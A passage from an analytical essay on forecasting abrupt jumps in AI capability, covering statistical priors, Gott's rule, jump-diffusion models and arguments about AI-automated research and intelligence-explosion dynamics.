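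However, if the forecaster starts the record at the first jump, that jump was certain to be included and provides no evidence about the rate. The recommended choice is then a = S, which gives 22%. People may have started the AI record in 2019 because the models of that time stood out, so it is hard to say which case applies.

One jump is too little evidence to show which prior is best, since the priors differ by up to one imaginary jump. Sevilla and Erdil's example of large earthquakes in Chile shows that forecasts from different priors move closer together with more data. Based on the last three earthquakes, the chance of another before 2030 was 62% under the scale-invariant prior and 76% under Laplace's rule with monthly trials. Based on the last 14, it was 55.6% and 60.5%.

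Waiting two years will not clearly show which forecast is better for AI either. A jump in that time is only 1.8 times as likely under the 40% forecast as under the 22% one, and two years without a jump are only 1.3 times as likely under the 22% forecast as under the 40% one.

A stricter definition makes things worse. If a jump must equal at least a year of progress, the record arguably contains none. Sevilla and Erdil use a = 1 in that case, so the forecast is 22% again. But the formula also gives 22% for a jump of ten or a hundred years' progress, since the record contains none of those either. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that the rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events because, before any evidence, it gives them a 50% chance of happening in the first time step. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version has the same fault, particularly when the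 record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

The alternative is an informative prior, such as one based on the historical rates of technological jumps. Suppose a forecaster estimates a rate of 1% a year from history and gives that estimate the weight of one jump observed in 100 years (both figures are invented). After one AI jump in seven years, the chance of another within two years is 1 − (107/109)^2 = 3.6%. Using the historical rate changes the answer about tenfold, far more than the choice among the three standard priors does. This improves the forecast only if the historical jumps resemble the ones in question, and most of the recorded ones were far larger relative to their trends than anything in the AI series.

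### How much longer a trend will last

The 22% also follows from an argument that seems not to depend on a prior. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published it in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). If someone observes a thing at no special moment, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime. For example, there is a one in three chance that it falls in the first third, which would leave at least twice as much time ahead as behind. In general, the chance that the time remaining is at least Y times the time already elapsed is 1 / (1 + Y).

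Gott thought of this rule at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. As *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) recounts, he gave it a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. The rule's 95% range for the remaining duration is from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is between about two months and 273 years.

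Scott Alexander's default for trends that nobody understands is Lindy's law, under which a thing should similarly last about as long again as it already has. On Astral Codex Ten, he dates the AI trend from 2019, expects it to last about seven more years and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22% (2/9).

He calls the seven years both an average and a median. Under the distribution behind his 22%, seven years is the median, and the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. If each trend's remaining duration is capped at 100 years, the mean is 19 years. With a cap of 1,000 years it is 35, and it keeps growing as the cap rises.

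This matters because some versions of Lindy's law do use the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about signs of alien technology, assumes that the expected remaining life is a constant c times the present age. The chance of surviving from age T to age T + t is then

(T / (T + t))^(1 + 1/c)

If the expected remaining life of a seven-year-old trend is seven years, c is 1 and the exponent is 2. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 40%, and its median remaining life is 2.9 years. The sentence "on average it will last another seven years" can therefore mean either a 22% or a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years.

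The starting date matters even more. Epoch AI's breakpoint suggests that the present rate of progress began in April 2024, and Gott's rule gives a trend of that age about a 43% chance of ending within two years. Counting from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, gives 3%. These dates mark the start of different trends, so a forecaster has to specify which trend might end. That trend could end in a slowdown, a lasting acceleration or a jump, and the rule doesn't give the probability of each.

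### What a trend's age can and cannot prove

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that Gott's formula holds for an observer who does not know how old the thing is. He denies that it holds once the age is known, which is the only case where anyone could use it to forecast. He argues that the forecaster should then take the lifetimes that seemed possible beforehand, discard those shorter than the present age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest, and that assuming a random arrival does not change the result.

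Someone who visits a property at a random time during a ten-year lease has a 50% chance of arriving in the first half, as Gott's rule implies. But a visitor who knows the lease's length and learns that it began three years ago knows that it has seven years left. Gott's rule would still give a 50% chance that it ends within the next three years.

In 1999 Caves proposed a bet to test the rule. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. Six were over ten years old, and for each he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so Gott could expect to win $3,000 across the six bets. Gott declined, and Caves confirmed in 2008 that he would have won all six.

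Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that his 95% range was right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. This is an impressive match, but the sample mixes leaders at every stage of their time in office, and Caves agrees that the rule should work for such a group. This does not show that the rule works for a leader known to have been in power for 30 years, or for one particular AI trend.

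According to Caves, Gott's rule is valid for a known age only under one prior, in which the probability density of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T². This prior suits something with no identifiable time scale. Dogs have a time scale, and AI progress has several, such as the time needed to build data centres and the rate at which companies can raise money for them. Alexander notes that forecasters who study the inputs expect companies to be able to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. His 22% is a fallback for someone who sets such knowledge aside.

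People who ask about AI also probably don't do so at a random moment. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* objects that interest in AI grows as the event gets closer. If the number of interested people grows exponentially, half of them live within about one doubling time of the event. If that number doubles every two years (an invented figure), the chance of the event coming within two years is about 50%, however old the trend is.

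### Starting from a more sensible prior

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to adapt Laplace's rule to an unprecedented event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at the same cost or less. By the end of 2020, AI researchers had worked for about 64 years without producing it. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

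Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have told researchers in 1956 that they had a 91% chance of success within ten years. His solution was to make the probability of success in the first trial an input. If that probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success in the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v is the number of imaginary successes, as before. He preferred a first-year chance of 1/300 with v = 1. After 64 failures, the yearly chance has fallen only to 1/364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

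The 1/300 came from comparisons with other ambitious projects and transformative technologies. One of his comparisons used 11 major scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. He found all of these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

He also defined trials by measures of effort instead of calendar years. The forecast rose from 4% to 8% when he counted percentage increases in researchers' total working time as trials, and to 15% when he counted increases in computing power, because he expected both to grow quickly. After weighting these versions, and giving 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built, he arrived at a central estimate of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

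That forecast dates from March 2021 and is mainly of historical interest now. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to AGI and how quickly it was approaching. He thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. Anyone rerunning the calculation today could include the growth in computing power since then, but it has no input for the scores of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

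His method is more useful for large jumps, where Laplace's rule does badly. AI has not had a jump of ten years' progress in the seven years since 2019. With a first-year chance of 1/50 (an invented figure) and v = 1, his method gives a 3.4% chance of one within the next two years, while Laplace's rule gives 22%. Without the evidence of seven years without such a jump, his method would have given 3.9%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the 1/50, so when people disagree about large jumps, it is more useful to debate that number than the updating.

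The forecast also depends on whether jumps happen at a constant rate per year or per unit of research effort. If effort doubles every two years, the next two years will contain slightly more of it than the past seven. Under the scale-invariant prior, one jump since 2019 then implies a 52% chance of another within two years if the rate is constant per unit of effort, compared with 22% if it is constant per year. The higher figure assumes that an hour of research is as likely to produce a jump as it was in 2019, but the easiest discoveries may already have been made.

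A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning and called the framework useless. Davidson knew that treating research as a series of equal trials was unrealistic, and he compared it with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the two approaches' estimates of the chance of success in the next trial differed by at most a factor of two. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not help anyone choose the first-trial probability, on which the forecast mostly depends.

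### How large the next jump might be

Planners need to know the likely size of jumps as well as their rate, because a jump of three months' progress and one of three years' progress call for very different preparations. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, modelled size and timing together. In their Step And Wait model, a technology's performance stays flat for a random time, then rises by a random amount. Waits and step sizes follow gamma distributions. Each technology has its own typical wait and step size, which they estimated partly from the other technologies.

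The model was tested on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, monitors and car batteries, with the last five years of data held back. The size and timing of the model's average step differed greatly between technologies. For fibre optics it was a ninefold improvement after less than two years, and for incandescent lamps it was an improvement of about 12% every 20 years.

| Forecasting method | Median error over five years (in log performance) |
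|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |
| No change | 0.24 |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 |

Adding information such as the number of competing technologies reduced the model's error to 0.13. This supports modelling progress in steps, but without that information the model was only slightly better than assuming no change. Sood and colleagues also counted any improvement as a step, however small, so most of their steps resemble ordinary AI model releases more than rare jumps. They found that technologies with long waits between past steps tend to take larger steps, which casts doubt on the common assumption in jump models that timing and size are unrelated.

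A gamma distribution has a thin tail, meaning that the probability of very large steps falls off exponentially. In a fat-tailed distribution, rare, very large values account for much of the total. The standard example is the power law:

P(size > x) = (m / x)^k

In the Pareto distribution of jump sizes, m is the smallest size that counts and k is the tail exponent. A lower k means a fatter tail. The mean is m × k / (k − 1) if k is above 1 and infinite otherwise. With k = 1.5, the mean is three times the minimum, and doubling the size threshold makes jumps that reach it about 2.8 times rarer.

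Research on the value of inventions gives some reason to consider fat-tailed distributions. The economists Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff examined several sets of inventions and found that the most valuable tenth of each set accounted for between 48% and 93% of its returns. However, a small technical advance can make a lot of money, so these figures do not show that capability gains are equally uneven.

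Suppose AI has had ten jumps, with sizes that follow a power law with k = 1.5. The chance that the next one is the largest yet is 1/11, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the largest. This is true for any distribution, as long as the jumps are independent and the distribution does not change. But the size of a new record depends on the distribution. Under the power law, jumps above the old record follow the same law with the record as their minimum, so a new record is on average three times the old one. Under an exponential distribution, a new record would on average exceed the old one by the size of an average jump, which after ten jumps typically makes it about a third larger.

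In the power-law case, the sample average is a poor estimate of the true mean. If the smallest jump is one month of progress, the true mean is three months. Only 7% of jumps exceed six months, but they contribute 41% of that mean. About half of all samples of ten contain no jump that large, and the average in those samples is typically about 1.9 months. A forecaster who has not yet seen a very large jump will therefore tend to underestimate the true mean.

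Ten jumps are also too few to establish how fat the tail is. The usual estimate of k is n, the number of jumps, divided by the sum of ln(size / m), and its standard error is about k / √n. With ten jumps and k = 1.5, the standard error is 0.47. The 95% range is then about 0.6 to 2.4, which includes values below 1, for which the mean is infinite. It would take 100 jumps to reduce the standard error to 0.15.

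Jump sizes may also not follow a power law. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, uses the generalised Pareto distribution to model values above a high threshold. One shape parameter determines whether the tail has an upper limit, falls exponentially or follows a power law. *Human life is unlimited* (2017) applied this distribution to people who had lived past 110. Their remaining lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution, which implies that human life has no fixed limit, although survival beyond that age was short.

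For AI, such a test would have almost no power. If the true tail is exponential, the shape parameter is zero, and an estimate of it from ten jumps has a standard error of about 0.32. The resulting 95% range extends from tails with a hard upper limit to power laws with infinite variance.

### Fat in hours, thin in doublings

Whether a tail is fat depends on the scale. Suppose that jumps in METR's time horizon average 1.5 doublings and that their sizes in doublings follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. A jump of d doublings multiplies the horizon by x = 2^d, so

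P(multiplied by more than x) = x^(−1 / (1.5 × ln 2)) = x^(−0.96)

Measured in hours, this distribution is a power law with an exponent below 1. The average jump is only 1.5 doublings, or 5.4 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but the average factor by which a jump multiplies the horizon is infinite. This is because about one jump in 770 would multiply the horizon more than a thousandfold, and rarer jumps would multiply it by far more.

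For most forecasts, doublings or months of progress are better units than hours. They match the way people measure a lead over the trend, and averages in these units are more likely to be finite. A power law in months of progress is a much stronger claim than a power law in hours. Ho and colleagues found that ECI scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the horizon, so a power law in ECI points is also a much stronger claim than one in hours.

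An infinite mean can also be a sign that the model omits a physical limit. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found this in data on deaths from wars and epidemics. The raw numbers have such fat tails that the mean seems infinite, yet no disaster can kill more people than are alive. They transform the data so that the upper limit moves to infinity, fit a tail to the result and then reverse the transformation, which gives a finite mean, often well above the sample average. The method needs a known limit, which for deaths is the world's population. Nobody knows the limit for a capability jump, although the computing power and research time available before a release must impose one.

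### Adding jumps to a trend

A complete forecast adds the jumps to an ordinary trend with ordinary errors. The economist Robert Merton introduced this kind of model, called a jump-diffusion model, for share prices in 1976. The illustration below uses one to estimate how far the ECI record will be above Epoch's current trend in two years. Only the trend comes directly from AI measurements.

| Input | Value | Basis |
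|---|---|---|
| Trend | 14 points a year | Slope of Epoch's September 2026 trend line |
| Ordinary error after two years | Standard deviation of 5.5 points | Random walk formula, assuming yearly shocks of 3 points and three past steps |
| Jumps so far | One in seven years | Judgement about what counts as a jump |
| Prior for the rate | Jeffreys (a = 1.5) | Convention |
| Smallest and average jump | 5 and 15 points | Assumption |
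| Tail of the sizes | Exponential, or a power law with k = 1.5 | Assumption |

Each run of the simulation draws a jump rate from the gamma distribution, a number of jumps for the two years, a size for each jump and an ordinary error. The lead over the trend is the sum of the jumps and the error. Over many runs, the shares settle at about the following values, which are probabilities calculated directly.

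| Lead over the trend after two years | No jumps in the model | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 14 points (one year of progress) | 0.5% | 19% | 14% |
| At least 28 points (two years) | almost 0 | 8% | 5% |
| At least 140 points (ten years) | almost 0 | 0.005% | 0.3% |

Without jumps, a one-year lead is very unlikely. Including them raises the probability about 30-fold or more, so for a lead that size, including jumps matters more than the shape of their tail. Leads of one or two years are less likely under the fat-tailed power law than under the exponential. Both distributions have the same average jump, but the power law reaches it with many small jumps and a few very large ones, so its median jump is 8 points, compared with 12 for the exponential. For a lead of ten years of progress, the power law gives a probability about 60 times as high as the exponential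 does.

The prior for the rate also has a large effect. In the power-law version, the chance of a one-year lead is 9% with a = 1 and 18% with a = 2. With the invented historical prior of one jump in 100 years, it is about 2%. A forecaster could defend any of these on the existing record, so anyone who publishes a figure of 14% should state the assumptions behind it.

The model also simplifies in ways that affect the result. It leaves out changes in slope, although the 2024 jump came with one, and allows for a slowdown only through the ordinary error. It also assumes that one jump does not make another more likely. A forecaster who estimates the ordinary error from a period that includes a jump, and then adds jumps separately, counts that jump twice.

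The 0.3% probability of a ten-year lead is the least reliable figure in the table. Ten years of progress at the present rate would be an absurdly large gain, and the power law gives it a noticeable probability only because the formula doesn't limit the size of a jump. For plans that depend on the far end of the table, estimating the most a single release could gain from the available computing power and ideas would be more useful than refining the tail exponent.

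## Jumps whose cause is not in past data

The best explosives up to 1938 were all chemical, so nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons by extrapolating from their power. The useful evidence came from physics. In 1939, physicists at several laboratories found that a uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons when it splits, and each of these might split another nucleus. This gave physicists a reason to expect far larger explosions before any appeared in the record.

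AI may have a similar mechanism. Suppose that AI tools add 1% to a company's research effort today, and that progress is proportional to effort. The contribution could stay at 1%, or it could double every two months, reaching 64% after a year and 512% after eighteen months, when the company would progress six times as fast as today. Up to today, the two cases differ by at most 0.14 ECI points a year, far less than the error in a single score. By Bayes' rule, data that are equally likely under two hypotheses do not change their odds. A forecaster who gave the doubling a 10% chance before seeing the scores should still give it 10% afterwards.

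When the cause of a jump is not in past data, forecasters can try a causal model, which splits the mechanism into steps they can measure before the whole has had a visible effect. But a missing step can ruin the forecast, and forecasters cannot tell from past scores that it is missing.

### Extrapolation and first principles

In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) contrasts two ways of forecasting. One extrapolates from what AI can do now and how fast that has changed. The other starts from how hard a task should be, given facts such as the human brain's computing power and the amount of available training data.

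Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but it does badly on tasks that AI cannot do at all. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers would always need a programmer to write rules for every contingency, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. A 2016 table of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics.

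His main economic example is Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and that productivity on them would rise by about 18%. Multiplying the three gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's forecast. If AI learned enough new kinds of task to raise the 20% to 60%, the estimate would triple.

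Erdil chose these cases because they failed, and most rely on a description of what AI is like rather than a fitted trend. The trend lines that METR and Epoch fit have done better over a year or two, but they mostly track abilities that AI already had in some form.

For the other method, Erdil starts from the brain, which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 by the age of 30. AI companies already have that much computing power but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10^45 operations. Erdil assumes that to find such an algorithm, people will need between the number of operations they have already used (10^26 to 10^30) and 10^45, with every power of ten equally likely. If the number of operations used grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover 3 of the 15 powers of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves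 this to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true chance should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The estimate's main weakness is its upper limit of 10^45, which is a physical bound on what evolution could have computed. The search may need far less, and with a limit of 10^36 the same method gives 50% before any adjustment. The method also estimates only when human-level AI might become possible, so a forecaster still needs a mechanism to judge whether it would arrive in a jump.

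### How research could speed itself up

The most discussed mechanism is AI that does AI research. The argument for an abrupt acceleration has three premises: AI does a growing share of the research, and eventually almost all of it; research effort improves AI software fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements; and neither computing power nor the need for experiments holds the research back.

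The second premise depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (Efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same performance with half the computing power.) Each new doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If AI supplies all the effort on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling also lets twice as many AI researchers run at once. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of

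2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The factor is 0.87 at r = 1.25, so progress speeds up, and 1.19 at r = 0.8, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. The table gives the total time as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes.

| r | Factor | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.3 | 24.6 | 164 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | never |
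| 1.25 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If the first doubling takes six months and r is 1.25, software efficiency would reach infinity after 46 months, for the same reason that a time horizon would if its doublings kept getting shorter. No real process can do this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that a better AI can help only once someone has built it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay as one of three quantities that govern the loop, along with how much research productivity rises with better AI and how quickly further improvement gets harder.

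Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. In the example, the first 13 doublings take 39 months, and after that efficiency doubles once a month. By the day the formula reaches infinity, efficiency has doubled 20 times, which is a millionfold gain. The limit removes the infinity but still leaves an enormous acceleration. If r falls below 1 as the easier ideas run out, the acceleration could end much sooner.

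Ord also notes that such models describe efficiency, not intelligence. They predict a rapidly growing number of equally able AI researchers. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### How much of the research AI does

Research can speed up abruptly even if automation advances steadily. Suppose a project consists of many necessary tasks and AI does its share of the work instantly. People still need their usual time for the rest, so the project speeds up by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − AI's share). This limit is 1.35 at a share of 26%, 5 at 80%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

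*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects company disclosures. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

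Writing code is only part of research, so the second series is more relevant, but it is weak evidence. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, as it acknowledged in September. If the log-odds of the share kept rising at the same rate, the share would pass 50% in October 2026 and 90% in January 2027, but two readings cannot show what kind of curve it follows. AI also tends to take over the easier work first, which leaves the slower and harder tasks to people.

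Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

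Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compared AI with human researchers at making research decisions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. This is some evidence that AI can help choose what to try as well as carry it out.

Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Ramez Naam also argues, based on OpenAI's internal work, that METR's trend overstates progress on real research. If he is right, the hardest part of research will take much longer to automate than one would expect from benchmarks. His four months of data are a good reason to doubt a forecast of full automation in early 2027, but too short a record to establish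 a lasting limit.

### Estimates of the returns

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which would put r above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but warned that the data and models behind such estimates are flawed.

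Small changes in the inputs can move r across the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 for the factor by which software efficiency grows each year, and of 2 to 3 for the yearly growth factor of staff numbers at leading companies. The last column below adds a higher figure for comparison.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if it triples | r if it quadruples |
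|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Anyone who overlooks some of the effort will overestimate r. For instance, counts of published papers in one field leave out ideas borrowed from the rest of AI. AI's own labour is also research effort, and it has grown very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold growth for both efficiency and effort, so their r is 1.

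Chan and colleagues calculate that with an r between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the formula above, reaching that tenfold pace takes 8.3 times as long as the first doubling of efficiency if r is 1.2, and 3.2 times as long if r is 1.9. The first doubling takes 7.6 months if efficiency initially grows 3-fold a year and 3.6 months if it grows 10-fold, so reaching the tenfold pace could take anywhere from one year to about five.

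### Chips and experiments

Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level and needs no more computing power to run than it does today. These AI researchers would also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments in 2024 and 10% on final training runs.

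Whether software alone can produce an explosion in AI capability depends heavily on how large useful experiments must be. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the limited data suggest it cannot if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Developers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, but other improvements may only show their value at full scale. A company could learn more about this by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this experiment but consider it expensive.

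New algorithms may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Past algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, which fits this picture. But researchers may have looked for such algorithms precisely because they expected more chips, and might find others if the supply stopped growing.

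A third possibility is a growth spurt that soon ends. If two parts of a system use equal resources and AI can reduce the use of only one, efficiency can at most double, however good the AI becomes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to a robot that helps pick apples, to express the worry that agents so far find only the easy improvements, or low-hanging fruit. The first few months of such a spurt could look just like the start of a lasting acceleration.

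Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about getting past bottlenecks. In their model, AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if automation advances fast enough. This is a useful reply to the claim that a single bottleneck must stop the process, but the speed of automation is also in dispute.

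### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine the premises into a test of when AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff or chips. Across models, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that a doubling of software efficiency adds the same. With r = 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to keep the pace steady, or grow by about 15% per point. A larger increase per point produces a self-sustaining acceleration.

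Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers very likely exaggerated.

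The conclusion depends on r, because the threshold is 15% divided by r. With the fourfold gain, the loop would sustain itself if r were above about 1.8, which is within Ho and Whitfill's range. With a twofold gain, r would have to be above 3.5. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. By the autumn, Anthropic's staff estimated the gain from their best internal model at about twelvefold. Going from fourfold to twelvefold would exceed the 15% threshold if the models gained fewer than about seven ECI points in between. Self-ratings are a poor basis for claiming that the threshold has been passed, but the calculation shows why the newest figures matter more than the average.

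In a July note on the work, METR (2026) called the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. It found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Multiplying the probabilities of the argument's premises can turn it into a forecast. Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without help. If the chance of sufficient returns is then 50% and the chance of no serious bottleneck is 40% (both invented figures), the result is 12%. Raising the two invented figures to 70% and 60% gives 25%. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier premises, because an AI that can do all the research may also find ways around a shortage of chips.

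The forecast must also specify what would count as a jump. Threefold yearly growth in software efficiency adds about 7 ECI points a year, half the present trend. Software progress would have to run at triple its present speed for a year to put the record 14 points, or one year's progress, above the trend. A company measuring its own models would see a steeper slope, but outsiders could see a jump, because companies use new models internally before they release them. At ten times today's pace, two models released three months apart would differ by what now takes two and a half years.

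### A new way to train

A new training method could also cause a jump, without any feedback from automated research. Under the ratio that Cunningham and colleagues use, a method that makes training k times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 × ln(k) ECI points. An 8.6-fold gain would therefore move the record one year ahead of the trend, and a hundredfold gain would add 30 points, or just over two years. For comparison, a year of software advances amounts to a 3-fold to 10-fold gain.

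The same ratio gives a rough limit on what a company could gain by reassigning its chips. If final training runs use 10% of its research computing power, putting all of that power into one run would add at most 15 ECI points. The company could do this only once, and would have to stop its experiments. These figures assume the past relation between compute and the ECI also holds for much larger gains.

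Erdil's example of a new method is using more computing power while a model answers, which sharply raised scores in mathematics. He expects many more such breaks over the next decade. However, a method that greatly improves results in one field can have only a small effect on an index that covers many, such as the ECI. On that index, OpenAI's o1, the model that introduced reasoning training, was only 1.7 points above Epoch's trend.

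*Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple "core of intelligence", and that once they do, a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will appear suddenly. It cites the human brain as evidence. The brain shows that better learning algorithms are possible, but it doesn't show that people will find one in a single step or that the first version will work well.

### One insight or many small ones

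Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, have long disagreed about whether AI capability will jump abruptly. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may depend on a few deep insights, so whoever finds the last one could gain an enormous lead very quickly. He points to evolution, since human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet only humans have built cities and rockets.

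Christiano replied in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution did not select for the ability to build rockets, whereas AI companies work directly on whatever is useful. He argued that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at research before anyone builds one that is superb at it, and that people will already be using the mediocre one. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That change would still be very rapid, but people would see it coming.

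The two views predict different things about a large gain and what surrounds it.

| | Favours a key insight | Favours steady competition |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the gain | One new idea, at little extra cost | Many improvements and more spending |
| Competitors | Stay far behind until they learn the idea | Catch up within months |
| Breadth | Unrelated abilities improve together | Gains are largest where companies invest most |
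| Automated research | Contributes little until it suddenly takes over | Grows useful well before it can work alone |

So far, most of the evidence supports Christiano's view. Other companies had their own reasoning models within months of o1, the gains were largest in programming and mathematics, and AI now does part of the research but cannot do all of it. But a rise from 1% to 26% in five months is rather fast for a gradual transition.

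In their one well-known test, set in early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This result favors Yudkowsky's forecast by at least two to one, though fast but steady progress would also have produced it.

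The smooth record since 2023 is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than it seems, because his view allows for years of ordinary progress before the decisive insight. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a record this smooth had an 80% chance if Yudkowsky was right and a 95% chance if Christiano was right. Someone who began with 30% confidence in Yudkowsky's view and 70% in Christiano's would lower their confidence in Yudkowsky's to about 27%.

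How quickly competitors catch up should be more informative. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, and a rival that kept to Epoch's earlier trend line would reach that score in about April 2027. If no rival is close by the end of 2027, and Anthropic has not greatly outspent its competitors, the case for a key insight will be much stronger.

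## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Yudkowsky and Christiano each have an unusually detailed theory of AI progress, whereas surveys and panels collect the views of hundreds or thousands of people. In principle, these people can add three kinds of information to a short capability series. Specialists may understand a mechanism before it affects any score, as nuclear physicists did in 1939. Employees of AI companies see results months before the public does. People who have watched many research programmes can compare the present one with others.

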